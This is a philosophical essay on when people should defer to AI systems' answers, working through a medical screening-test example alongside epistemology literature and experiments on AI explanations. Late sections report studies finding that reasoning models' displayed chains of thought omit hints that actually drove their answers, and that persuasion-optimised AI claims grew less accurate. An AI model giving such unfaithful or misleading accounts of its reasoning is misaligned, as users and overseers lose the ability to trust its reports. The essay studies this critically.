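On either of these readings, Ben needs some reason to think that the system gets such questions right if he is to believe the 9%. The choice between them matters more for what else he may count on. When an honest doctor says she is certain, her certainty is further evidence. But if the system is an instrument, "I am certain" is just another output, and Ben would need to know how often the system is wrong when it produces those words.

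### The demand to think for oneself

Even if Ben can rationally defer, some philosophers would think less of him for it. The classic statement of this view is Kant's 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, which urges people to have the courage to use their own understanding. Kant complains that it is comfortable to have "a book that thinks for me" and a physician who decides what one eats, and his complaint would easily extend to a chatbot.

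Kant, however, blames only people whose dependence comes from a lack of courage or resolve, not of understanding. That describes Ana, when she accepts the argument on the train without checking it, better than Ben. But Kant also thinks that most people could learn to think for themselves after a few mistakes. Most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists learned the counting method in one session, so Ben may be partly to blame too.

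Hardwig calls the ideal of thinking for oneself romantic and unrealistic. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer (2005) attacks it in more detail. He compares three strategies for an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy. Credulity means finding out what most experts believe and believing it. Scepticism means suspending judgement straight away. Critical thinking means assessing the arguments and evidence while giving no weight to who endorses them.

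When experts agree, a critical thinker who comes to agree with them has gained nothing over credulity. One who disagrees is probably wrong, and one who can't decide will probably miss a truth. When experts are divided, a critical thinker who can't decide has gained nothing over scepticism, and one who reaches a conclusion has little reason to trust it, since better-informed people couldn't settle the matter. Huemer compares choosing between the experts' judgment and one's own to choosing between two measuring devices, one 80% accurate and the other 60% accurate. Nobody would choose the less accurate device, and Huemer thinks it makes no difference if that device is one's own mind.

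He also raises a problem for teachers of critical thinking. Suppose a student who has passed the course studies a problem in moral philosophy carefully and reports a conclusion to the teacher. Few teachers would adopt the student's view on that basis. But if the method isn't reliable enough in the student's hands to convince the teacher, it is hard to see why it should convince the student.

Huemer's argument for credulity doesn't fully extend to AI, because credulity means following the majority of experts and a chatbot's reply is not a poll of experts. He also accepts that people may have to think critically about matters nobody discusses publicly, such as decisions in their own lives, and about matters on which experts are biased in a way that ordinary people aren't. In the screening test case, how well the test works is a matter for experts, but no expert has published anything on whether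 Ana had symptoms.

Vaidya (2013) replies that rational assent always requires at least minimal critical thinking. This seems right, since even a credulous person has to judge who the experts are and whether they agree. But minimal critical thinking is only some thought about what to believe and why, and Ben could do that without learning any probability theory.

Something also seems wrong with a person who outsources nearly all their thinking, even out of love for the truth. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, finds this puzzling, because deferring to experts is usually the better way to get true beliefs. If Stan hears on the radio that the hockey player Wayne Gretzky would still be the league's leading points scorer without any of his 894 goals, he would be silly to go through the box scores himself. If a chemist tells Luna the molecular formula of caffeine, she could try to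 work it out herself, but she would probably bungle the measurements.

Matheson thinks that people can think for themselves while getting their reasons from others, so long as they evaluate those reasons. The opposite of thinking for oneself is mere deference. So Ana can think for herself about an argument that an AI system wrote, whereas Ben merely defers.

Matheson thinks that someone like Ana gains understanding, among other things. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, reports that Matheson also thinks such a person can deal better with apparent defeaters, meaning information that seems to remove or weaken the justification for a belief. If a friend says that she tested positive on the same test and turned out to be ill, Ben has no idea whether this should worry him or whether the AI took such cases into account. Ana can see that the argument already includes people like the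 friend, who are the 9 among the 98.

Levy thinks "intellectual autonomy" is a bad name for the virtue. He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise the virtue of "shouting down", which they define as refusing to listen to someone only when, and only as far as, that is right. This virtue mostly consists of listening respectfully, so its name is misleading. Levy thinks "autonomy" misleads in the same way, since people who have the virtue it names mostly think with others or defer to them. He also thinks the name does harm. When conspiracy theorists tell people to "do your own research", critics usually mock them for not having done any, which concedes that doing it would have been admirable. Levy proposes the name "intellectual interdependence" instead, without suggesting that anyone should be servile.

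Levy and Matheson disagree less than their titles suggest, because neither admires the solitary thinker. The change of name still affects what one would ask Ben. Someone who admires autonomy would ask why he didn't work out the answer himself, while Levy would ask whether he relied on a suitable source and responded sensibly to the information it gave him.

Autonomy may also come in degrees. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, describe it in terms of four features that people can have in varying degrees: working things out oneself, trusting others for good reason, forming beliefs in a way that doesn't bypass one's own abilities, and believing conscientiously. In their main example, a nine-year-old who uses the writing assistant Grammarly has minimal autonomy, while a professional editor who uses the same program keeps a high degree of it because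 she is more competent and understands AI better.

This fits Ana and Ben better than a simple choice between thinking and deferring. Ben has not worked anything out for himself, but if he has checked how well the system does on such questions, he may score quite well on trusting for good reason and conscientiousness. Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people maintain an illusion of competence while becoming dependent. Ben would be an example if he followed the four lines, felt he now understood screening tests, and went back to the system for every later question about them.

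### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

So far Ben has had no opinion to give up, but most people have at least a hunch when they consult someone who knows better. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for a person if it is substantially better placed than that person to find the truth in some domain. The same system could therefore be an authority for Ben but not for a statistician. The question is what the person should do with their own reasons once the authority has given its answer.

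Linda Zagzebski's answer in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) is preemption. When an authority believes a claim p, that gives a person a reason to believe it that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Zagzebski takes the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Two people who bring a dispute to an arbitrator must not weigh the arbitrator's decision against their own arguments, since the decision was supposed to settle what to do. Raz thinks an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they have better than relying on their own judgement would. Zagzebski applies the same idea to belief, and she allows that an authority can be a person, an object or even a strategy. An AI system could therefore be an authority even if it does not give testimony.

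The main argument for preemption is that if a source has a better track record than the user, the user will do best by always adopting its answer, and any compromise will lower their accuracy. On the total-evidence view, the user should instead weigh the source's answer together with their own reasons, giving it as much weight as the source's reliability warrants.

Some numbers help to show how much the two views differ. Suppose a system answers yes/no questions correctly 95% of the time and a user does so 70% of the time. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the errors are independent, so the user is right 70% of the time whether or not the system is. Of 1,000 questions, they would answer:

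| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 665 | 35 |
| User wrong | 285 | 15 |

The system and the user disagree on 320 questions, and the system is right on 285 of those, or 89%. They agree on the other 680 and are right on 665, or 98%. Taken alone, the system's verdict gives odds of 19 to 1 that its answer is right (95/5), and the user's gives odds of 7 to 3 (70/30). The odds that the system is right are therefore 19 ÷ (7/3), or about 8 to 1, when they disagree, and 19 × (7/3), or about 44 to 1, when they agree.

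A user who practises preemption adopts the system's answer every time and gets 950 right. If the user instead overruled the system in one disagreement out of five, chosen at random, they would lose 57 correct answers and gain only 7, and their score would fall to 900. The track-record argument therefore counts against that kind of compromise, but not against the total-evidence view. A user who weighs the evidence correctly never overrules the system here, because the odds still favour its answer by 8 to 1, and so gives the same 1,000 answers as the user who practises preemption.

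They differ in how confident they are. The preemptive user is 95% confident every time, which is right on average but too high for the disagreements and too low for the agreements. This matters if a mistake would be serious. The system makes 50 errors, and 35 of them are among the 320 disagreements. A user with time to get a second opinion on only a third of the questions should choose nearly all of them from the disagreements, which would turn up 70% of the system's errors. A user who had discarded their own view would not know which questions to choose. A defender of preemption could reply that users may remember their old view for this purpose, as long as they don't treat it as a reason for belief, but they would then be using it much as they would use a reason.

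Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), argues that preemption works especially badly when the person and the authority already agree. In the example, a user with good reasons of their own would have to give up those reasons on learning that the system shares their conclusion, and would end up 95% confident when they could have been 98%.

But the 98% holds only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose 800 of the questions are easy and 200 are hard. The system gets all the easy ones and 150 of the hard ones right, and the user gets 600 easy ones and 100 hard ones right. Their overall scores are still 95% and 70%. But even if their errors are independent among the hard questions, the system is now right in 92% of disagreements and 96% of agreements, so the user learns less from their own view. They learn nothing from it if they form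 it by reading the system's argument and would have found any argument convincing. Ben is in that position, so his agreement with the 9% should not change his confidence.

### When the two views give different answers

In the example, the user could never rationally overrule the system, because the user's judgement was always weaker evidence than the system's. That changes if the user has strong evidence that the system lacks on a particular question. To outweigh a verdict that is right 95% of the time, this evidence would have to favour the other answer by more than 19 to 1. If it favoured the other answer by 30 to 1, the odds that the system was right would be 19 to 30, or a 39% chance.

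Ana's symptoms make a smaller difference, but the system's verdict of 9% was also less decisive. Her symptoms raised her odds of illness before the test elevenfold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9. Multiplying the system's odds of 10 to 99 by 11 gives 110 to 99, or 53%, the same figure she got by counting. Ana should conclude that she is more likely to be ill than not under the total-evidence view, but not under preemption.

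Defenders of preemption can reply that if a doctor whose advice had always been sensible told a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Similarly, Ana could say that the system was an authority only on people who come to screening without symptoms, so it never was one on her. She could also tell it about her symptoms and adopt its new answer. This is a good reply, and telling the system is often the best thing to do. But Ana must first realise that her symptoms matter, and to do that she must still be using her own reasons.

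The total-evidence view has a practical weakness too. It is the better rule for people who know how reliable their own judgement is, but many don't. If the user in the example believed they were right 97% of the time, they would side with themselves in every disagreement and get only 700 answers right, whereas preemption would have given them 950. Huemer makes the same point against combining one's own assessment with the experts'. More information would help an ideal reasoner, but people tend to give their own impressions too much weight, and he thinks the possible gain is too small to justify the risk.

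Other critics accept parts of Zagzebski's view. Keren argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that an authority's word is preemptive, but that Raz's justification for this does not carry over from politics to belief. Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that neither replacing one's reasons nor adding to them is right as a general policy. The numbers partly support Lackey. A person who is confident in a vague hunch would do better to replace it with the system's answer, while a person who knows a definite fact the system lacks would do better to add that fact to the system's answer.

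### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange, who takes the total-evidence side, grants that the track-record argument looks especially strong for AI, because some systems are very accurate in narrow fields and don't get tired. But he thinks AI makes three familiar objections to preemption more serious.

The first is uncritical deference. No authority considers everything, and a user who discards their own reasons may discard one that the authority missed. Lange thinks an opaque system with an impressive record encourages people to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Ana typed in only a test result, but she could easily feel that such a knowledgeable reply must cover her case. The hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues offers some support for this worry, since people who saw the AI's reasoning made less use of information they knew the AI didn't have.

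Lange's next objection is that preemption can trap people in communities with bad authorities, because it requires them to set aside the reasons that might have led them to leave. AI systems can also shape what their users see. Lange adds that such systems show no hesitation or doubt, so their users have fewer signs that something is wrong. This last point is more convincing for a program that labels X-rays than for a chatbot, which can hedge, contradict itself or make a visible arithmetic mistake. But such a mistake won't help a reader who, like Ben, doesn't know enough to spot it.

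A final objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with the output of a diagnostic system may get only a verdict in return. Chatbots also give reasons, but reasons that a user can't assess are a poor substitute for ones they can. Ben, for example, gets four lines of argument but can't tell whether they are any good.

Lange proposes that users should defer to an AI system that qualifies as an authority unless one of four things is true:

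- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The figures from the example show why each condition matters. A system that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time outside its usual domain, or on a type of question it keeps getting wrong. In those cases the user's 70% would be better. If two systems, each right 95% of the time and with independent errors, give opposite answers, their verdicts cancel out. Hardwig's layperson would then suspend judgement if possible. On the total-evidence view, the user's own opinion breaks the tie and deserves 70% confidence. The last condition covers Ana's symptoms.

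When none of the four exceptions applies, Lange's user simply defers, which looks a lot like preemption with exceptions. But the user keeps their own reasons and goes on watching for signs that an exception applies. This takes effort and a system that lets users notice problems. Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify as authorities, because they need that feature as well as sustained accuracy in their domain and continuing checks on their reliability. He thinks medical imaging systems can come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

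Ben can deal with most of Lange's list without knowing any probability theory. He can find out whether anyone has tested the system on questions about medical tests and whether it is known to make certain mistakes, and he can ask the clinic whether it agrees with the 9%. He will have more trouble with the last item, because if he also had symptoms, he might not realize that they affect the 9%. His best option is to tell the system and the clinic everything about why he took the test, including details that seem irrelevant.

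## What an argument is worth to someone who cannot judge it

If the AI system had replied only "about 9%", Ben could still have relied on the figure to the extent that the system usually gets such questions right. The four lines of argument that came with it make him feel surer. Since the bad argument for 90% would have convinced him just as well, it is doubtful whether they should.

### Argument and authority

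A reader who fully understands an argument gains little from knowing the reputation of the person who made it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Neither gives any reasons, and a listener reasonably thinks the geologist's claim is 90% likely to be true and the boy's 10%. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener knows enough to understand them, the geologist now has a slight advantage at best.

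An argument's quality still matters once the listener knows the speaker's expertise. Suppose one speaker gives a good argument about physics and another gives a bad one. If the listener then learns that both are physicists, or that both are clowns, the good argument is still much better than the bad one.

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a sprinkler. It runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" knowledge of the night. (The term has nothing to do with medical screening.)

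Expert opinion is connected to the truth through a similar chain:

truth of the claim → quality of the argument → expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Someone who knows only what the expert believes can infer that a good argument probably exists, and so that the claim is probably true. Someone who already knows how good the argument is doesn't need that inference:

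P(true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(true, given the argument)

Once Ana has checked that 9/98 is 9.2%, she can ignore the system's reputation for that calculation, even if she learns that it gets most arithmetic wrong. Its reputation still matters for the three figures she took on trust, and for judging whether the argument leaves anything out. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can do entirely without authority, because a good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence and some steps take years of experience to judge. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. But he also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

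Ben is different because he doesn't know how good the argument is. He knows how good it seems to him, which depends partly on its quality but also on its wording, layout and how familiar it sounds. Yudkowsky restricts his claim to listeners who can process the argument, and says that for anyone else the speaker is "simply uttering mystical syllables". Ben therefore still needs to know how reliable the system is. Once he knows that, the argument can help him only if arguments for right answers seem better to him than arguments for wrong ones.

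### Being convinced as evidence

Alexander (2019), in *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes reading pseudohistory when he was young, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, and finding it so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so stupid. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds.

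Alexander finally escaped by reading other cranks. Several were almost as gifted as Velikovsky and seemed to have practically proved their theories, but the theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood can't have been a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor strike. If four incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least three of them are false. Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and refuses to be persuaded otherwise, however good the arguments sound. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, and he limits it mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

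He defends the policy in Bayesian terms. If false arguments sound exactly as convincing to someone as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their belief should not change.

Ben may not be that gullible. Suppose that half of the claims he considers are true, and that he finds the case convincing for 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Out of 200 claims, 95 true ones and 80 false ones convince him. A claim that convinces him has a 95/175 chance of being true, or 54%, so he has learned almost nothing from being convinced. A competent judge might find the case convincing for 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. A claim that convinces her has a 90/110 chance of being true, or 82%.

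| | Convinced by true claims | Convinced by false claims | Chance the claim is true if convinced | Chance the claim is true if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Competent judge | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

The last column shows that Ben learns much more when an argument fails to convince him. Only 25 claims leave him unconvinced, and 20 of them are false. If even Ben can see something wrong with an argument, there is probably something wrong with it, though this won't happen often.

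The argument adds even less if Ben already has good reason to trust the verdict. Suppose the system is right about 95% of such questions, and its right and wrong answers convince him at the rates in the table. Finding the argument convincing would then raise his confidence from 95% to 95.8%, and the competent judge's from 95% to 98.8%.

All this assumes that the system is arguing for its own answer. Suppose Ben instead asks it to argue that he is almost certainly ill. It will probably do so, and it would have argued the opposite if he had asked for that, so its argument for illness is no evidence that he is ill. Ben has lost the system's verdict, which was the most valuable part of the reply to him, and has kept only the argument, which is worth four percentage points. He could easily do this by accident, for example by asking "Why does a positive result mean that I'm ill?"

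Even those four points depend on who is arguing. A good enough advocate could make a convincing case for nearly any false claim, and if the 80% rose to 95%, Ben's conviction would be no evidence for the claim. AI systems are already very good advocates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters picked the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, did an average of eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses. They shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

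That result doesn't show that the AI misled anyone, since it might have persuaded people by giving them more relevant facts. The paper cites earlier work in which argumentative conversations full of facts were especially good at changing people's minds about policy. But the supposed facts in a conversation can be wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Someone who can't check the claims is likely to find them persuasive whether or not they are true.

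### The cost of not listening

Epistemic learned helplessness is a sensible policy for Ben on this subject. With the numbers above, if he stopped letting arguments persuade him, he would lose 95 true beliefs and avoid 80 false ones. That is a small loss, especially if false beliefs do more harm than true ones do good. Ana, who can judge the arguments, would lose 90 true beliefs and avoid only 20 false ones, so the policy would be a bad one for her.

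Alexander thinks the policy also has a downside for society. He thinks people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only people who can notice when something everyone believes is wrong. He adds that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird to people who grow up in certain circles. Under the policy, people keep their existing beliefs whether or not they had good reason to hold them.

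Like most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists, Ben may have started out believing that a positive result makes illness very likely. If all he did was refuse to be argued out of that belief, he would stay badly wrong. Alexander avoided this problem because he still listened to archaeologists while ignoring the cranks' arguments. He similarly defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, since many of the studies are wrong and medicine has institutions that sift through them. So Ben can discount the AI's argument and still accept its verdict if he has grounds for thinking the system is reliable.

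This might be hard for him, though. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, argues that the experience of something seeming clearly true can be damaging, because in some cases it may simply cause a person to believe it. If so, Ben can't always decide how much an argument will move him. He may do better to look at the verdict first, decide how much he trusts the source, and then read the reasons.

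### The feeling of understanding

An argument can also affect when Ben stops asking questions. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, distinguishes understanding something from the feeling that one understands it. People don't have time to get to the bottom of everything, so they need some sign that they have thought about a matter enough. Nguyen suggests that they often use the feeling of understanding, which he calls clarity. They keep looking into something confusing until it seems clear, then move on.

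This is a reasonable habit, but an argument can feel clear to someone who doesn't understand it. In the studies Nguyen discusses, people were more likely to believe a statement if they had seen it before or if it was in a more legible font. He also cites a Bayesian analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that ease of processing is a good guide to truth when most of the statements a person meets are true, and that it becomes a better guide as the proportion of true statements rises. By that standard, Ben won't often be misled if he relies on a very accurate system. But that would be because the system is accurate, and its occasional wrong answers could feel just as clear to him as the right ones.

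In the screening test, for example, the bad argument for 90% has one step and the argument for 9% has four, so the bad argument is if anything clearer.

Ease is only the simplest form of clarity. People who understand a subject can also see how its parts connect, explain new cases and tell others about it. Nguyen thinks a manipulator would try to give people the feelings that come with these abilities. A conspiracy theory does this well, because anyone who accepts it can suddenly explain almost every event and disagreement. Its inventor also has an advantage over honest teachers, who have to deal with the truth's complications. The imitation of understanding only has to satisfy people enough that they stop looking before they find its flaws.

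None of this requires an intention to deceive. Nguyen compares such environments to an excellent pastry shop, which is bad for his attempts to eat healthily even though nobody there wishes him harm. Chatbots may be similar, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like satisfying explanations. Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, and his own examples are conspiracy theories and institutions' numerical scores, such as national quality-of-life rankings. But experiments with AI explanations give his account some support.

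### What explanations do to trust

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering, participants saw a reply from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

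| Theta's reply included | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Averaged over right and wrong answers, people were correct 44.5% of the time with only the answer, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. These figures are low because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, which is also why people agreed with Theta's unexplained answers more often when those answers were wrong.

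The experiment also bears on Nguyen's idea. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, people said they would probably ask a follow-up question in 65.3% of cases. With an explanation, that fell to 27.6%. For right answers, it fell from 71.4% to 28.2%. Explanations made people less inclined to ask further questions, by about as much when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

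Kim and colleagues produced Theta's explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. Because ChatGPT was told which side to argue, these explanations may have been better or worse than the ones a system gives for its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues found them similar in nature to ordinary replies.

Some of these explanations contradicted themselves. The one for the wrong answer about Brazil said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave the population of Brazil as about 213 million and that of South America as about 430 million. Readers could spot this error without knowing any geography, because 213 is only about half of 430, but they could not have spotted it from the answer alone. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

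But Ben shouldn't conclude much from an argument that doesn't contradict itself. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, and 3 of the 12 for wrong answers did. If these figures held more widely, noticing no contradiction would raise the chance that an answer was right from 50% to 57% (12/21), which is close to the 54% in the earlier example.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that measured the value of conviction more directly. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw an AI system's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents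 for each one they correctly identified as right or wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the system's reasoning trace, the text a model produces on its way to an answer. A third saw an explanation written afterward by another model, which had been instructed to explain why the answer was correct. A fourth saw a summary of the trace, and a fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

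When participants accepted an answer, it was right 53.3% of the time if they had seen only the answer, 56.2% if they had seen the one-sided explanation and 57.9% if they had seen the reasoning trace. A coin toss would have given 50%. So these readers' conviction, like Ben's, was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are right. Their figures support this only for the one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. People who saw a trace accepted 75.0% of right answers but only 54.0% of wrong ones, almost the same as people who saw no reasoning. Even among participants who said they couldn't solve the problem, 58.9% of judgements were correct with a trace and 46.7% without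 one. This suggests that an argument can help someone like Ben a little, but each group had only 25 people, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

The participants judged answers less accurately when they thought the reasoning had helped them. When they said that a trace had helped them understand how the system got its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said that it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. As with Ben, an argument was more informative when it left them unsatisfied.

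Half of the answers in both experiments were wrong by design. If a system were nearly always right, explanations that made people accept more of its answers would mostly improve people's accuracy, but they would still be a bad way to find the system's errors.

### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

Ben might also value the four lines as a record of how the system arrived at 9%, like the working a pupil shows a teacher. He couldn't tell whether the working was correct, but he could at least see that the system had done some.

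Many current models produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer, but this text may leave out what led to the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints to the answer into their questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Later studies, cited by Palod and colleagues, found only a loose connection between whether a model's reasoning trace was correct and whether its answer was. Users may not see the original trace, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead.

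The system might therefore have produced the 9% because similar examples appear in many textbooks, or because Ben's question hinted at it, and then produced a counting argument to match. If so, the four lines aren't evidence of a careful process, and they are more like an advocate's argument than Ben realises.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, draw a drastic conclusion from findings like these. They recommend that developers and teachers actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They argue that text that looks like thinking encourages people to treat the system as a mind, and that AI's reputation for superior intelligence makes it seem like a mind worth deferring to. They end the paper a little more moderately, calling for caution in general and active limits where the stakes are high.

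Lack and colleagues don't think that making the displayed reasoning faithful would be enough. An honest account of how a system reached a wrong answer is still an argument for that answer, and may not help anyone reject it. They prefer evidence like that from clinical trials. Doctors often don't know exactly how a drug works, but they can prescribe it sensibly because trials have shown that it does. This is good advice for Ben, who could learn more from a test of the system's accuracy than from any number of arguments he can't assess. However, their argument is conceptual and includes no new data, and other researchers' experiments have had more mixed results than their recommendation suggests.

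A sound argument is sound wherever it came from. Ana can check the steps of the counting argument whether the system used it to find the 9%, copied it from a textbook or made it up afterwards. If the system gave her only a number, she would not see the starting figure of 1%, which was wrong for someone with her symptoms.

The origin of an argument still matters to Ana in one way. If the system settled on 9% for some other reason and then looked for support, its argument is more likely to leave out whatever counts against that figure, so she should look harder for omissions. She also has to trust her own judgement when she finds one. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which some participants saw AI explanations that conflicted with known medical facts and responded, "the model must know something I don't".

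The reply doesn't help Ben, because he can't ignore where the argument came from until he recognises that it is sound. He should still keep the four lines to show a nurse at the clinic. She could tell him whether 9% sounds about right without seeing them, but the lines also let her see that the argument starts from 10 ill people in 1,000 and ask him why he took the test.

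## Knowing the limits of the system

Ben can't judge the argument for the 9%, so how far he should believe that figure depends on how often the system gets such questions right. But a system can be right nearly every time without its user knowing. Does Ben need to know that the system is reliable, or is its reliability enough?

### Being reliable and being known to be reliable

A reliabilist would say that reliability is enough for justification, as long as Ben has no defeater, such as a news report that the system makes up medical figures. An internalist would say that justification depends on what is available from Ben's own point of view, so he also needs some reason to think the system is reliable.

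Suppose Ben chooses between two apps by their logos. One answers 98% of questions like his correctly and the other 60%, and he happens to choose the better one. Whether a reliabilist can call his belief justified depends on how one describes his method. Believing this app gives him the correct answer 98% of the time, while believing the app with the nicer logo does so 79% of the time if the nicer logo is equally likely to belong to either. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The condition about defeaters also has the odd effect that Ben's justification is safest if he never looks for any. A reliabilist could count warnings that Ben would easily have found, but then it matters again what a sensible person in his position would have done.

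Suppose the company has quietly replaced the well-tested system with one that is right only 60% of the time. The internalist still calls the user's belief justified, although four in ten beliefs he forms this way will be false. This verdict is uncomfortable, but it seems right about his rationality, because it would be unreasonable to ignore good tests over a change he had no way of suspecting. The reliabilist is more convincing about knowledge, since even a correct answer from the worse system would depend a lot on luck.

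Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's "computational reliabilism", which combines the two answers. On this theory, belief in a computer's results is justified by the reliability of the process, even if nobody can follow its inner workings. But the theory also expects people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. These can come from formal testing, checks that the results hold up when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, or experts. Schmidt and Blatt think this demand makes sense for a theory meant to guide action, because a person deciding whether to trust a system can judge its reliability only from their own evidence.

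Schmidt and Blatt argue that the whole process leading to someone's belief has to be reliable, including what the person does with the output. In their example, a robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A newcomer concludes that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's weaknesses stays cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. How reliable the process must be depends on the stakes. They suggest that someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays may know this well enough if a mistake would cost a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous.

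### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a system gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and 90% of a user's questions are easy. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 18 of the 900 easy ones and 40 of the 100 hard ones wrong. Its average accuracy is about 94%, but more than two thirds of its errors are on the hard questions. A user who knows only the average will expect about 6 errors on the hard questions instead of 40.

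If the user can't tell the two kinds apart, 94% is the right confidence for a question picked at random, but people don't pick their questions at random. Someone who looks up easy things elsewhere and saves the hard ones for the system might ask as many hard questions as easy ones, and the system's average accuracy would then be 79%. A published score has the same weakness, because it depends on the mix of questions in the test.

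Real systems are at least this uneven. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions reviewed by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, and the worst got 57.7%. When the models had to answer in their own words, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. This score isn't directly comparable to the multiple-choice results because it isn't a percentage of right answers. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong rule or didn't exist.

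A layperson could not easily have guessed where the models were weak. They did best on questions of medium complexity and worse on both harder questions and simple ones, such as which authority is competent to decide a matter. Manrique and colleagues also found a negative correlation (−0.46) between relevance and correctness, so answers that addressed the question well were not more likely to be correct. The models had no internet access, so a chatbot that looks up the law might do better. But someone who had read only the score of 90.5% would have far too much confidence in a written legal opinion from the same model.

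Even for a single kind of question, an average can also mislead if some answers are much rarer than others. Suppose an AI system reads scans for the illness in the screening-test case and has the same error rates as the test. It is right about 91% of the time overall, because it correctly clears most of the healthy people, but when it says that someone is ill, it is right only 9% of the time. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that much over-reliance on AI consists of treating the system's reliability as the probability that its suggestion is right, and ignoring how likely the suggestion was beforehand.

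### Confidence signals

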